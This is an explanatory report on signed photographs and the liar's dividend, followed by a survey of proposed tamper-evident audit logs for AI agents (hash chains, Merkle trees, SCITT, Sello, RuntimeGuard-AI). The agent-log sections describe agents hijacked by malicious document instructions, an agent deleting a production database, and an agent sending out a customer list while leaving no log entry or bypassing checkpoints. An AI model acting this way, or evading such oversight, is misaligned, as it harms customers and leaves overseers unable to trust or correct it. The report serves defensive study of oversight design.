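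Camera signatures should make unsigned photographs less believable, though the nearest test used headlines. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones more believable. Pawelczyk and colleagues recount that adding "Verified" marks to some headlines removed that effect. People seem to notice when a positive mark is missing, at least if they see it often enough on other items. How strongly they would react to an unsigned photograph is unknown, and Young and colleagues call for research on how people respond to a mixture of media with and without provenance.

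### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Schiff and colleagues tested it in five survey experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real politician making offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story or video fake. The politician either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

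Two of the experiments compared text with video. The table shows how much each reply increased support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations:

| Reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | None | None |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | None | 0.14 |

("None" means no statistically significant effect.)

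For text, these gains are substantial for a single statement. In 2021, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. For video, the lie failed in three of four tests. That is reassuring, but the experiments ended before convincing video generators became widely available, and the one success came in 2022. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen to 8%, from 22% in 2021.

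A later German experiment found a liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants who then read that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the clip. But whereas Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence, this experiment compared it with an apology, which confirms the misconduct, so some of the difference may be a penalty for confessing.

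No published experiment seems to have tested whether a signature reduces the dividend. The closest evidence comes from one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, in which a fact-check that rejected the politician's lie removed the gain in support. That gain had been small, at 0.08 standard deviations.

A signature could remove only the part of the dividend that depends on doubt about the recording. In the German study, participants' belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.2 points in an exploratory analysis. Schiff and colleagues also found that support often rose without a clear fall in belief that the scandal had happened. Some voters apparently want a reason to stay loyal, and a valid signature may not change their minds.

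*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a model, not a measurement. It defines the dividend on a genuine unsigned recording as a reasonable viewer's estimate of the chance that the recording is fake. In the earlier invented example, that chance rose from 10% to 53% once cameras signed 90% of genuine images. The dividend on signed recordings is zero because the model assumes that nobody can forge a signature. The paper calls the higher dividend on unsigned recordings "a price on not signing".

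A missing signature may harm the wrong person. If a bystander films a police officer beating someone, but their old phone can't sign the video, the officer benefits from the missing signature.

In court, a denial can be useful even if the judges don't believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which examines the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying someone cloned the audio. Presumably the prosecution then has to spend time and money answering the claim. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adds that people may have to reveal raw sensor data or location traces to rebut an accusation of fakery.

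### People who can't sign, or don't dare to

Sam Gregory of WITNESS has long campaigned for signing cameras but has set out many of the objections to them. Gregory helped write *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, a 2019 WITNESS report on fourteen dilemmas these tools create. It warned that the tools could leave behind people with older hardware, that modified phones would be unable to produce verifiable recordings, and that others could use the tools for surveillance. WITNESS wants provenance to be optional and to show how someone made a picture, not who made it. Gregory has since worked on C2PA's guiding principles and its analysis of possible harms.

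The most serious danger is exposure, because a signed record of the time and place of a protest video could help the police find the person who filmed it. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes the standard as infrastructure for sharing "data and trust signals about media and its creators". C2PA responds that fields such as name and location are optional, and that a photographer can redact them later.

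Redaction can't remove the certificate, because validators need it. If a camera reuses its certificate, an anonymous protest photograph can be linked to the photographer's other pictures. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each picture, but the standard doesn't require every manufacturer to do this. Redaction also doesn't delete copies of the original manifest that a program has already stored online.

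Social pressure can make an optional field hard to leave empty. If most photographers include a location, an editor may ask why one didn't, and C2PA's format shows when someone has removed a statement. Participants in the 2023 experiment rated an honest post lower because its history was incomplete. That history lacked a record of an edit, not a location, but most viewers may not distinguish between the two.

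Money is a simpler obstacle, because a witness with a cheap or second-hand phone can't use the phone's protected hardware to sign a recording at capture, regardless of what the standard allows. Open-source apps could make signing possible on some of these phones, but with weaker protection for the keys.

Modified phones are harder to accommodate. Some journalists and activists replace the standard version of Android with another, such as GrapheneOS, for better protection against spyware. Their phones would presumably fail Google's check for certified software. The check makes forgery harder, but it would also force some of the people with most reason to fear surveillance to choose between that protection and a signature that others trust.

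C2PA, whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, chooses which certificate authorities and products go on its lists. Without a gatekeeper, a forger could create a new certificate authority. But this arrangement lets a few large firms decide whose evidence appears as trusted, and a government could pressure them. C2PA at least publishes its requirements and lets any company apply, while Apple alone decides who can make a reference image.

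Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* reports that one long-established news organisation declined to join C2PA because it saw its brand as its credibility and feared that another standard might weaken it. An engineer at a North American newsroom had problems at every step. The software that received pictures stripped their manifests until the vendor fixed it, and the publishing system then removed them anyway. If well-funded newsrooms struggle, a freelance photographer or a small human rights group will probably struggle more.

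### What Apple's servers know

Apple's system exposes less about photographers than most C2PA cameras do. Its reference images don't need to include a location, and the public signature is the same for everyone. Gregory credits Apple with separating trust in an image from the photographer's identity.

The public can't link a reference image to a phone, but Apple's system has to do so to keep a running fraud score for each sensor. It receives the sensor's identifiers and must retain some information between pictures. According to 9to5Mac, Apple designed the process so that the company can't access the raw photograph.

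Outsiders can verify only part of that promise. Before Apple introduced Reference Image, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered the part of the server system that runs on phones (*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, 2026). They note that Apple doesn't provide reproducible builds, which would let anyone compile the source code and confirm that the result matches the software on the servers. This isn't evidence that Apple is breaking its promise, but it means a dissident has to trust Apple as well as the mathematics.

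Photographers also depend on reaching the servers. Some governments commit their worst abuses during internet shutdowns. An iPhone can still record a signed negative during a shutdown, but the photographer can't turn it into a finished reference image until the connection returns. Apple could withdraw the service from a country, or a government could block it. A Pixel 10 may suit photographers in these conditions better because it needs no connection to sign.

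### Evidence from real use

A platform could settle much of the dispute about viewers by showing camera labels to a random half of its users. It would learn most from genuine but unsigned pictures taken in countries where few phones sign photographs. If users who saw camera labels believed those pictures as often as the other users did, the fear of a two-tier system would look exaggerated, at least at that level of coverage. The platform should also test signed photographs with false captions. If labels made those captions more believable, viewers would be repeating the mistake they made with the padlock. Large platforms have to start showing provenance information in California in January 2027 and could run the test then.

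To test the liar's dividend, researchers could wait for a public figure to dismiss a signed recording as fake, then tell a random half of a survey sample that the signature is valid. They would need to ask about support for the public figure as well as belief in the recording, since one can change without the other.

Newsrooms, courts and human rights investigators could use their records to count how often they reject unsigned material that later proves genuine. Breaking the counts down by country and type of phone, they could check whether such rejections increase as signing spreads. It is harder to learn how often signing exposes photographers, because a government that identifies one through a manifest has no reason to announce it. Apple, Google and the certificate authorities could at least publish how many official demands they receive for signing records and how often they hand over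 anything that identifies a device.

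## Published proposals for tamper-evident logs of AI agent actions

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions such as sending emails, changing files or making payments, often over many steps without anyone approving each one. Its owner usually learns what it did from a log, but people can forge or alter log entries, just as they can photographs. Several engineers therefore want to make genuine records of an agent's work checkable from the start, as camera makers are trying to do for photographs, rather than judge afterwards whether a record is false.

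*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong, but can't find out without linked records.

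Ordinary logs are weak evidence in such a dispute because each company writes its own. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that when an agent has a bug or has been taken over by malicious instructions in a document, the code that misbehaves also writes the log. The company running the agent may also have reasons to change the entries. The DigiNotar investigators had a similar problem because the intruder controlled the servers that held the logs. Commercial monitoring tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse collect their data from inside the agent's process. Figuera considers them essential for debugging because they show the agent's prompts and reasoning, but they depend on the party whose conduct is in question.

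Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) observe in *Agent Flight Recorder* that agents now make thousands of tool calls over hours or days, and that they usually fail through a wrong sequence of actions, not a single wrong answer. In 2025, for example, a coding agent deleted a company's production database. To explain such an incident, investigators need to know what the agent had read, which safety rule checked the command, whether a person approved it, and the order of these events.

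### Hash chains

The simplest way to protect the order of records is a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes this format for agent logs:

hash stored in record N = SHA-256(record N − 1)

Suppose the user's agent logs four records: the user asks for a cheap flight, the agent contacts the agency, the agency offers a business-class ticket, and the agent accepts. If someone later changes "business" to "economy" in record 3, that record no longer matches the hash stored in record 4.

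However, anyone who holds the whole chain can rewrite it. For example, they can change record 3, compute its new hash, put that into record 4, and continue to the end, which leaves a chain as consistent as the original. Sharif concedes that a chain doesn't reveal false records if the attacker can also modify all the later ones. Signing each record stops an outsider who lacks the key, but not an operator who has it. Sharif therefore recommends storing a hash of each finished session in a separate append-only system.

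Checking a chain is also slow when the log has millions of records. An auditor who holds only the latest hash and wants to confirm that record 3 belongs to the log needs the data for every later link.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root. With eight records, the tree looks like this, where H1–2 is the hash of H1 and H2 together:

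| Level | Hashes |
| --- | --- |
| Root | H1–8 |
| Halves | H1–4, H5–8 |
| Pairs | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
| Single records | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

Suppose an auditor has the root and a copy of record 3. To prove that the log includes this record, its operator sends just three hashes: H4, H1–2 and H5–8. The auditor then:

1. hashes record 3 to get H3, and combines it with H4 to get H3–4.
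2. combines H1–2 with H3–4 to get H1–4.
3. combines H1–4 with H5–8 and compares the result with the root.

If they match, record 3 is in the log exactly as the auditor has it. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven records.

Each step doubles the part of the log that the proof covers, so a proof for a log with n records needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built an agent log whose proofs took 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, at 10,000 entries. Zhang also cites Crosby and Wallach, who showed in 2009 that a proof for a log of 80 million events can be as small as 3 KB and estimated that a hash chain might need 800 MB.

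A consistency proof shows that earlier records have not changed as the log has grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root, H1–4, when the log had four records. When the log has eight records, the operator sends H5–8, and the auditor combines it with H1–4. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are unchanged. Other log sizes may need a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

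The auditor must have kept the earlier root, though, because someone who holds the entire tree can rebuild it with different records, just as they can rebuild a chain. The tree's advantage is that outsiders can guard against this by saving the 32-byte root instead of a copy of the log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer helps. They tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten different positions and counted how often their checks noticed:

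| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and roots stored outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last record because no later record contained its hash. A checker could not detect a second version of the log from its contents alone, since each version was internally consistent. The perfect scores depend on the checker having genuine hashes to compare with. For example, Bindschaedler and colleagues say that detecting whether an intruder has cut off the end of the log requires a copy on another machine.

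They stored the outside hashes on a public blockchain, which suits companies that haven't agreed on who should keep them. Recording each event took about 0.05 milliseconds and 512 bytes. They estimated that saving a hash after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Saving hashes less often is cheaper but gives an intruder longer to alter recent records unnoticed. At one event per second, saving every 100 events leaves 100 seconds between saves.

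### How the web made certificates public

Browsers already depend on Merkle trees. After DigiNotar and other authorities had issued false certificates, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, which they published in 2013. It makes a certificate authority's work visible to the people it could harm:

- Logs are public Merkle trees of certificates. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to include it. Chrome has required such promises for all new certificates since 2018.
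- Monitors read the logs and look for certificates that a site's owner didn't request.
- Witnesses are independent parties who check that each new root is consistent with the last one, then sign it. This makes it hard for a log's operator to show different versions to different people.

The original design included the first two and relied on observers comparing roots to catch a dishonest log operator. Figuera traces the idea of witnesses signing the roots to 2016 work by Syta and colleagues.

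In September 2015 Google learned from the logs that Symantec's Thawte brand had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. By contrast, DigiNotar's false Google certificate had gone unnoticed for weeks.

Certificate Transparency preserves evidence of what a certificate authority did. It doesn't prevent the authority from issuing a false certificate, and its logs don't check whether a certificate is right. Zhang makes the same distinction for agents, whose logs show who claimed what and when, even if the claim is false.

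The Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group is extending this approach to other kinds of statements. It is part of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Under SCITT's design, someone signs a statement about a product, such as a piece of software, and submits it to a log service, which returns a signed receipt. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the design to AI agents.

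### Who signs the record

The published designs use similar cryptography but differ in who vouches for the record:

| Design | Who signs | Whom a reader has to trust | Measured cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Audit Trail | The agent, optionally | The agent's operator | None published |
| SCITT agent profile | The operator signs the record, and an independent custodian signs a receipt | The custodian | None published |
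| Right to History | The owner's own machine | The recording program, the computer and its owner | Up to 1.3 ms per action (median) |
| Notarized Agents | The service that receives the agent's call | The service | 0.45 ms (median) and 467 bytes per receipt, without network time |

Each record in Sharif's Agent Audit Trail lists the agent, its software version, the session, the time, the type of action and the outcome. The seven action types include tool calls, decisions, delegation to another agent and escalation to a human. The records contain hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the data itself. This protects privacy, but the hash of a booking request is useful only to someone who has kept the request. If a person has a legal right to have a record erased, the operator replaces it with a placeholder that keeps the original hash, so auditors can still check the rest of the chain.

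The optional signature uses the agent's own key, which the operator normally controls. In the flight dispute, the booking agency could therefore rewrite the log one day and produce a consistent version the next. The format would help most inside a company that wants to understand its own agents, or where an outsider already holds the session hashes.

Emirdag addresses rewriting by adding a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. The operator records each "material action", such as a payment, a contract, access to regulated data or a decision that affects someone's rights. The record covers what the agent received and produced, which tools it used and who authorised it, and can include a hash of its reasoning. The custodian checks that the record follows directly from the previous one, adds it to the chain and signs a receipt.

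The operator can't later replace a record without contradicting the receipt. The custodian also rejects records whose capture time, which the operator supplies, is more than five minutes old. The operator could therefore present an old event as new, but couldn't insert it among earlier records. Emirdag acknowledges that the operator and custodian could fabricate evidence together, and that the scheme gives no protection if one organisation plays both roles. Each record needs the previous record's hash, so an agent that does several things at once has to put its records in a single queue.

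Zhang's Right to History is meant for people who run agents on their own computers, where no outside company keeps a log. Zhang argues that they have a right to a complete, verifiable record of what agents did on their hardware. Agents submit their actions to a prototype program, PunkGo, which records the actor, the type of action (observe, create, change or execute), the target and the time. Owners can require their approval for certain actions, and the log includes both the request and the answer. The log leaves out attempts that PunkGo blocks because the agent lacks permission.

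PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person's agents. But producing a proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries in the log, and the software slowed so much as the log grew that testing it with 100,000 was impractical. Zhang attributes the slowdown to how the prototype loads hashes and expects a better implementation to fix it.

PunkGo protects the log from agents, but not from someone with full control of the computer, who could stop the program and rebuild the tree. An airline would therefore have little reason to accept the log as proof against the airline unless an outside party had saved the tree's roots. PunkGo also relies on agents to report the results of the commands they execute. The user's log could show that the agent reported asking for a cheap fare, but not what the agency received.

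Figuera's answer is to have the service sign, because it was present at the event but is independent of the agent and its operator. Figuera compares this to notaries, who for centuries have recorded other people's transactions. In the protocol, called Sello:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
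2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log.
5. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

A compromised agent can't forge a receipt because it never has the service's signing key. If the booking agency had issued a receipt, the user could hash the original request for a cheap flight and show that the agency had received exactly that request. The receipt wouldn't show what the agency then requested from the airline.

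Services can also lie, alone or together with the operator, so Figuera assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest. If someone steals a service's key, Sello rejects receipts logged after the key was revoked. It ignores the time in the receipt itself because the thief could have backdated it. Signed photographs need independent time-stamps for the same reason.

An inclusion proof covers only the receipts that the owner receives. If the log holds 20 matching receipts and its operator returns only ten, all ten pass every check. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log or using several logs, but the first version of Sello doesn't guarantee that the owner receives every matching receipt.

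Creating a receipt takes little computation, and an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These measurements come from an ordinary laptop with a simulated log. Figuera didn't measure how long it takes to reach a real log, but a service could answer the agent before submitting the receipt.

I think Figuera's design would provide the strongest evidence in the flight dispute, because the receipt would come from a company that might have to pay the refund. It also requires the most from companies that gain nothing from it. Sharif's format requires only the operator's cooperation, so it is easier to adopt but much less convincing to an opponent.

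### Linking the records of several companies

Kühlewind, of Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, propose an architecture in which the user's software, each agent and each service record their own part of the work, rather than relying on a single signer. Every request carries a shared identifier and a reference to the event that led to it, so an auditor can later put the records together.

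There are four types of record. The last column shows what they might contain in the flight example:

| Type | What it records | Flight booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | Instructions, answers and approvals | The user asks for a cheap flight |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and its limits | The user's agent lets the agency's agent spend up to €200 |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | The user approves a higher limit |
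| Action | What happened where the action took effect | The airline issues a business-class ticket |

If the agency's agent authorised the airline's agent to charge €900 but the user never approved a higher limit, the auditor can trace the fault to the agency. If the user's own agent had raised the limit without permission, the agency could use the same records to defend itself.

The architecture allows two further kinds of evidence. Attestation shows which software made the record and how it was configured at the time, much as Google checks that a Pixel phone is running its genuine camera app. A transparency log shows that the record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since. People who need only modest assurance can leave out either or both, while anyone worried that one log might be compromised can register each record with several.

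Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted and the record store as only partly trusted. They want each service to record the request it received rather than the agent's description of it. They acknowledge that the architecture fails if a service refuses to record what happened or all the parties collude.

Linking records also creates a privacy problem, because an identifier that helps an auditor follow a booking could also help companies track a user across services. The architecture would allow a different identifier for each service, or encryption that only the auditor can remove. A public log could hold just a hash of each record, but even that would reveal when something happened.

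### Drafts and prototypes

None of these designs is a standard. The proposals by Sharif, by Emirdag, and by Kühlewind and Birkholz are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF without its endorsement. A draft lapses after six months unless it is renewed. Sharif's March version was due to expire on 29 September 2026 and Emirdag's April version on 15 October. The current version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, from 7 September, expires in March 2027. Figuera and Zhang are independent researchers who have published preprints. The record format in Emirdag's draft is based on a specification published by Emirdag's company, VERIDIC.

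In May, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* for a session to form a working group. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft were the other proponents. The group would have defined common formats for audit records and ways to pass the linking information between companies, using existing standards where possible. The proponents expected about 100 people to attend the session. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and no reason appears in the request's public history. Kühlewind and Birkholz continued to revise their architecture afterwards.

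Evidence of real use is limited. Zhang tested PunkGo on a single computer. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic workloads, plus 38 events from real coding-agent sessions, and made their blockchain entries on a test network.

Some companies and open-source projects offer signed agent records. Figuera compared the features of seven other systems and found that most put the signing key with the agent or its operator. Attested Intelligence, for example, sells a program that signs a receipt for every tool call but runs under the operator's control. Signet, an open-source project, is closer to Figuera's approach because the server that provides a tool can sign its own response, but Signet doesn't publish receipts to a public log. The comparison doesn't cover how many people use each system.

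Figuera acknowledged in May 2026 that nobody had adopted Sello and that services have no inherent reason to issue receipts. Certificate Transparency had an advantage because Chrome could reject unlogged certificates, whereas an agent's owner who insisted on Sello receipts would have had no services to use.

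## What such logs would show an overseer

If each company in the flight dispute had kept one of these logs, with hashes or receipts held by outsiders, none could have rewritten its records undetected after the customer complained. As with signed photographs, anyone can check the records long after the event, once a dispute gives them a reason to.

Logs can also settle disputes between parties who distrust each other. An airline that holds a signed request for a business-class seat can show that the agency's agent sent it. But Kühlewind and Birkholz think that an agent's record of its own actions, while useful for monitoring, isn't enough by itself to give a third party evidence that the operator can't disown.

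However, many investigations involve no such distrust. A company that wants to know why its own agent made a mistake has no reason to falsify the log, so a complete ordinary log is enough. Tamper evidence is more valuable when blame or money is at stake between companies, or when an attacker could have accessed the log, as the intruder did at DigiNotar.

### When a missing record is a warning

A viewer can infer little from a photograph's lack of a signature, because most photographers have never owned a camera that signs. But an operator can require each of its agents to log every action and refuse to run any that don't, so coverage can approach 100% without new equipment. If a bank statement then shows a payment that isn't in the log, the operator has good reason to investigate.

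A missing record is a stronger warning when few records are lost by accident. Suppose an operator's agents take 1,000,000 actions a month, and 100 go unrecorded because an agent or an intruder avoided the log. If crashes and network faults lose another 10,000 records, only about 1% of the missing records are due to avoidance, compared with half if faults lose just 100.

Reliable logging slows a system down. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI, a prototype checkpoint that decides whether each AI request complies with a policy and signs a receipt for the decision. If the checkpoint responds before saving the record, a crash can erase the evidence of a request that has already gone ahead. On the test computer, waiting for the record to be saved raised the median delay from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 milliseconds and cut throughput from about 27,000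 requests a second to about 240. Extra threads didn't help because the software saves records one at a time to keep them in order.

A delay of 16 milliseconds hardly matters to an agent that takes seconds to choose its next step, but a company that sends thousands of agents through one checkpoint could reach the limit. Beshane also reports that the released prototype of an earlier version didn't reproduce its published performance figures. This is a reason to be cautious about other designs that only their inventors have measured.

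### Nine entries for ten calls

Suppose a company's agent makes ten calls to outside services in an afternoon, but its log omits the tenth, which sent a list of customers to a file-sharing service. The log is incomplete, yet every signature is valid and every hash matches, because nobody has altered the nine entries it contains.

If the tenth entry was once in the log and someone removed it, a hash saved elsewhere beforehand would expose the removal. If the agent never wrote the entry, the company needs evidence from another program or party that handled the call:

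| Design | What could reveal the tenth call | What would leave it hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Audit Trail | Nothing in the log | The agent didn't write an entry |
| SCITT agent profile | The custodian's receipt | The operator never submitted a record |
| Right to History | PunkGo's log | The agent could act without going through PunkGo |
| RuntimeGuard-AI | The checkpoint's record of its decision | The call bypassed the checkpoint |
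| Sello | A receipt from the file-sharing service | The service issues no receipts, or the public log doesn't return this one |
| Linked records from several companies | The file-sharing service's own record | The service refuses to record the call |

RuntimeGuard-AI numbers its records and rejects a log with a gap in the sequence. If the checkpoint recorded ten calls and someone deleted number seven, the gap would show. But if one of the ten calls had bypassed the checkpoint, it would never have received a number, and the other nine would be numbered one to nine without a gap. Beshane doesn't claim to protect against such bypasses, and concedes that whoever holds the signing key could suppress recent records before the software seals them into a signed batch. A client who had kept the receipt could expose the suppression.

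Sello has the best chance of revealing the tenth call, because the evidence comes from a service that neither the agent nor its operator controls. The owner would find ten receipts but only nine log entries. Figuera suggests comparing the receipts with the log as a future extension. A call that appears only in the agent's log would also be suspicious, because either the agent invented it or the service withheld a receipt.

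Figuera concedes that an agent can avoid leaving receipts by not calling participating services. Its owner then can't distinguish an idle agent from one that acted elsewhere. Deleting a folder on the company's own computer also produces no receipt, because no outside service is involved. As a partial remedy, Figuera suggests, but hasn't built, an extension in which selected services issue "heartbeat" receipts at regular intervals, so that an interruption would be evidence of suppression. But the operator could block the heartbeats, and they wouldn't reveal a call to a service outside the scheme.

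A service could also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. An overseer might still detect the fraud if a real transaction would have involved several independent services and the others have no record of it.

Even accurate receipts can be hard to find. Rekor, the public log Sello currently uses, may not support searches by the code that links receipts to an agent's token, so owners could need an additional index. Figuera suggests that a log's operator could sign a statement that its search results are complete up to a given point in the log. If the operator had omitted a receipt, the owner could use the false statement against them.

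Partial adoption would help more against repeated misconduct than against a single act. If a share r of services issues receipts, and an agent makes k unlogged calls to different services without regard to which ones do, then

chance that at least one call leaves a receipt = 1 − (1 − r)^k

If 20% of services issued receipts, one unlogged call would have a 20% chance of leaving a receipt, and ten would have an 89% chance of leaving at least one. These figures are too high if the agent or its operator prefers services that don't issue receipts.

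### What an accurate log leaves out

An entry can be false from the start. RuntimeGuard-AI doesn't verify the model name, user identity or time that another program gives it. It signs a record of whatever it received, just as a camera signs a photograph of a screen. A receipt signed by the receiving service is better evidence of what reached that service, but it usually doesn't show why the agent sent it.

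In the example, even a perfect record of the tenth call wouldn't show whether the agent shared the customer list because an employee asked it to, because it misunderstood a request, or because it followed instructions in a malicious document. The agent's prompts and reasoning might help, and Figuera considers them complementary to receipts. But a signature on the agent's explanation shows only that nobody has changed it since it was signed, not that it gives the real reason. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't solve the problem of aligning the model behind the agent with the goals its developers and users intend.

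An action log doesn't measure harm. An agent with permission to issue refunds could send 500 to the wrong customers, and every entry would accurately record an authorised payment. To discover the mistake, someone would have to compare the payments with the customers' complaints.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective human oversight, and that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls tend to miss these causes. For example, a log may show that a manager approved a payment at 14:02 but not whether the manager understood it. Kühlewind and Birkholz want identifiable records of approvals, refusals and cases where an agent should have asked a person but didn't. Such records would reveal some failures of oversight, though an auditor would still have to judge whether an approval was more than a formality.

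The architecture is also meant for reconstructing events afterwards, and doesn't cover enforcement while the agent is working. An overseer who finds the tenth call in an audit a month later can tell who was responsible, but can't get the customer list back.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Someone also has to read the log. The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to find the numerical addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission, which Fina said were for internal testing. Fina submitted them to the public Certificate Transparency logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

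Cloudflare was better placed than most organisations to notice, because it operates some of these logs and offers its customers a monitor that warns them about false certificates. In its account of the incident, *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits, "We failed three times." Its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. It had no adequate filter for the huge number of certificates issued for its own names, and staff couldn't keep up with manual reviews. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare hadn't enabled them for all of its domains.

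A Hacker News user pointed out a suspicious certificate on 1 September. Cloudflare received reports through its vulnerability programme on 2 and 3 September, but staff misclassified both. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team, which declared an incident about 55 hours after the Hacker News post. Within 15 minutes the team had used the logs to identify nine of the twelve certificates. Fina had already revoked most of the twelve, some within minutes of issuing them, and revoked the last three the next morning.

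Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate its service. The logs couldn't show whether anyone had, because they record a certificate's existence but not its use. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare had no way to verify this.

Without transparency logs, Cloudflare might never have known about Fina's certificates, though it calls the detection lucky. Browsers require authorities to log their certificates, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't. Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs, and those programs would still have accepted them.

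Overseers of AI agents could face a similar volume of records. If a company ran 1,000 agents that each took 1,000 actions a day, they would produce a million log entries daily. A person reading one entry every five seconds for eight hours would get through 5,760 of them, or about 0.6%. Software could read them all, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. Cloudflare had never switched on some of its alerts for a similar reason.

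### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals a service's signing key can forge receipts for things agents never did. In Sello, the thief can't backdate those receipts, because revocation is based on the public log's dates.

The owner still has a problem with receipts logged between the theft and its discovery. If the service revokes the key only from the day of discovery, forgeries logged before then will pass. If it revokes the key from the day of the theft, the owner loses genuine receipts too, as photographers lose genuine pictures taken after a camera key is stolen. Owners may also keep using an old copy of the key list, so some could accept forgeries for up to 24 hours after the revocation. In the first version, a single operator signs the list of services' keys, an arrangement Figuera describes as a stopgap. RuntimeGuard-AI has no revocation system yet.

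Signatures on agent logs probably don't need to stay secure for as long as signatures on photographs. A photograph may matter for decades, and someone may break its signature algorithm in that time, but companies will probably need most agent records for only months or a few years.

### Confidentiality and deletion

Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that agents' records can reveal a lot about the user, what the user wanted and the data the agent handled. An overseer needs some of these details to judge an action, but a competitor or a thief might want them too.

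The usual solution is to publish only hashes and keep the contents elsewhere. Beshane points out that a hash doesn't conceal information with few possible values. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, for example, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly to see which one matches. Sello's encryption hides what a receipt contains, but the public log still shows which service signed it. Receipts for the same token also share a visible code, so an outsider could count how often an unnamed agent used a clinic's booking service.

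Linked records can expose a company's internal work to its business partners, because the shared identifiers reveal roughly how large a task was and who took part. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list of participants with a meaningless code when a request leaves the company, and storing the key only at the company. This protects trade secrets, but an outside auditor needs the company's help to identify the participants.

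Figuera proposes encrypting each receipt for the regulator as well as the owner, so that the regulator can read it without the owner's cooperation. Nobody has implemented this in Sello. Owners would find it harder to withhold evidence, but anyone who stole the regulator's key could read every receipt encrypted for the regulator.

An append-only log also conflicts with a person's right to have data deleted. An operator can delete the contents and keep the hash, as Sharif suggests, and the auditor will see that something is missing but not what it was. A dishonest operator could use a deletion request as a pretext for removing awkward evidence. In Sello, destroying the decryption key would make all past receipts unreadable, so an owner can't use this method to delete only one person's data.

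### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require logs for some AI agents. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. Only remote biometric identification systems have required minimum contents for their logs, which must include, among other things, the times of each use and the people who verified the results.

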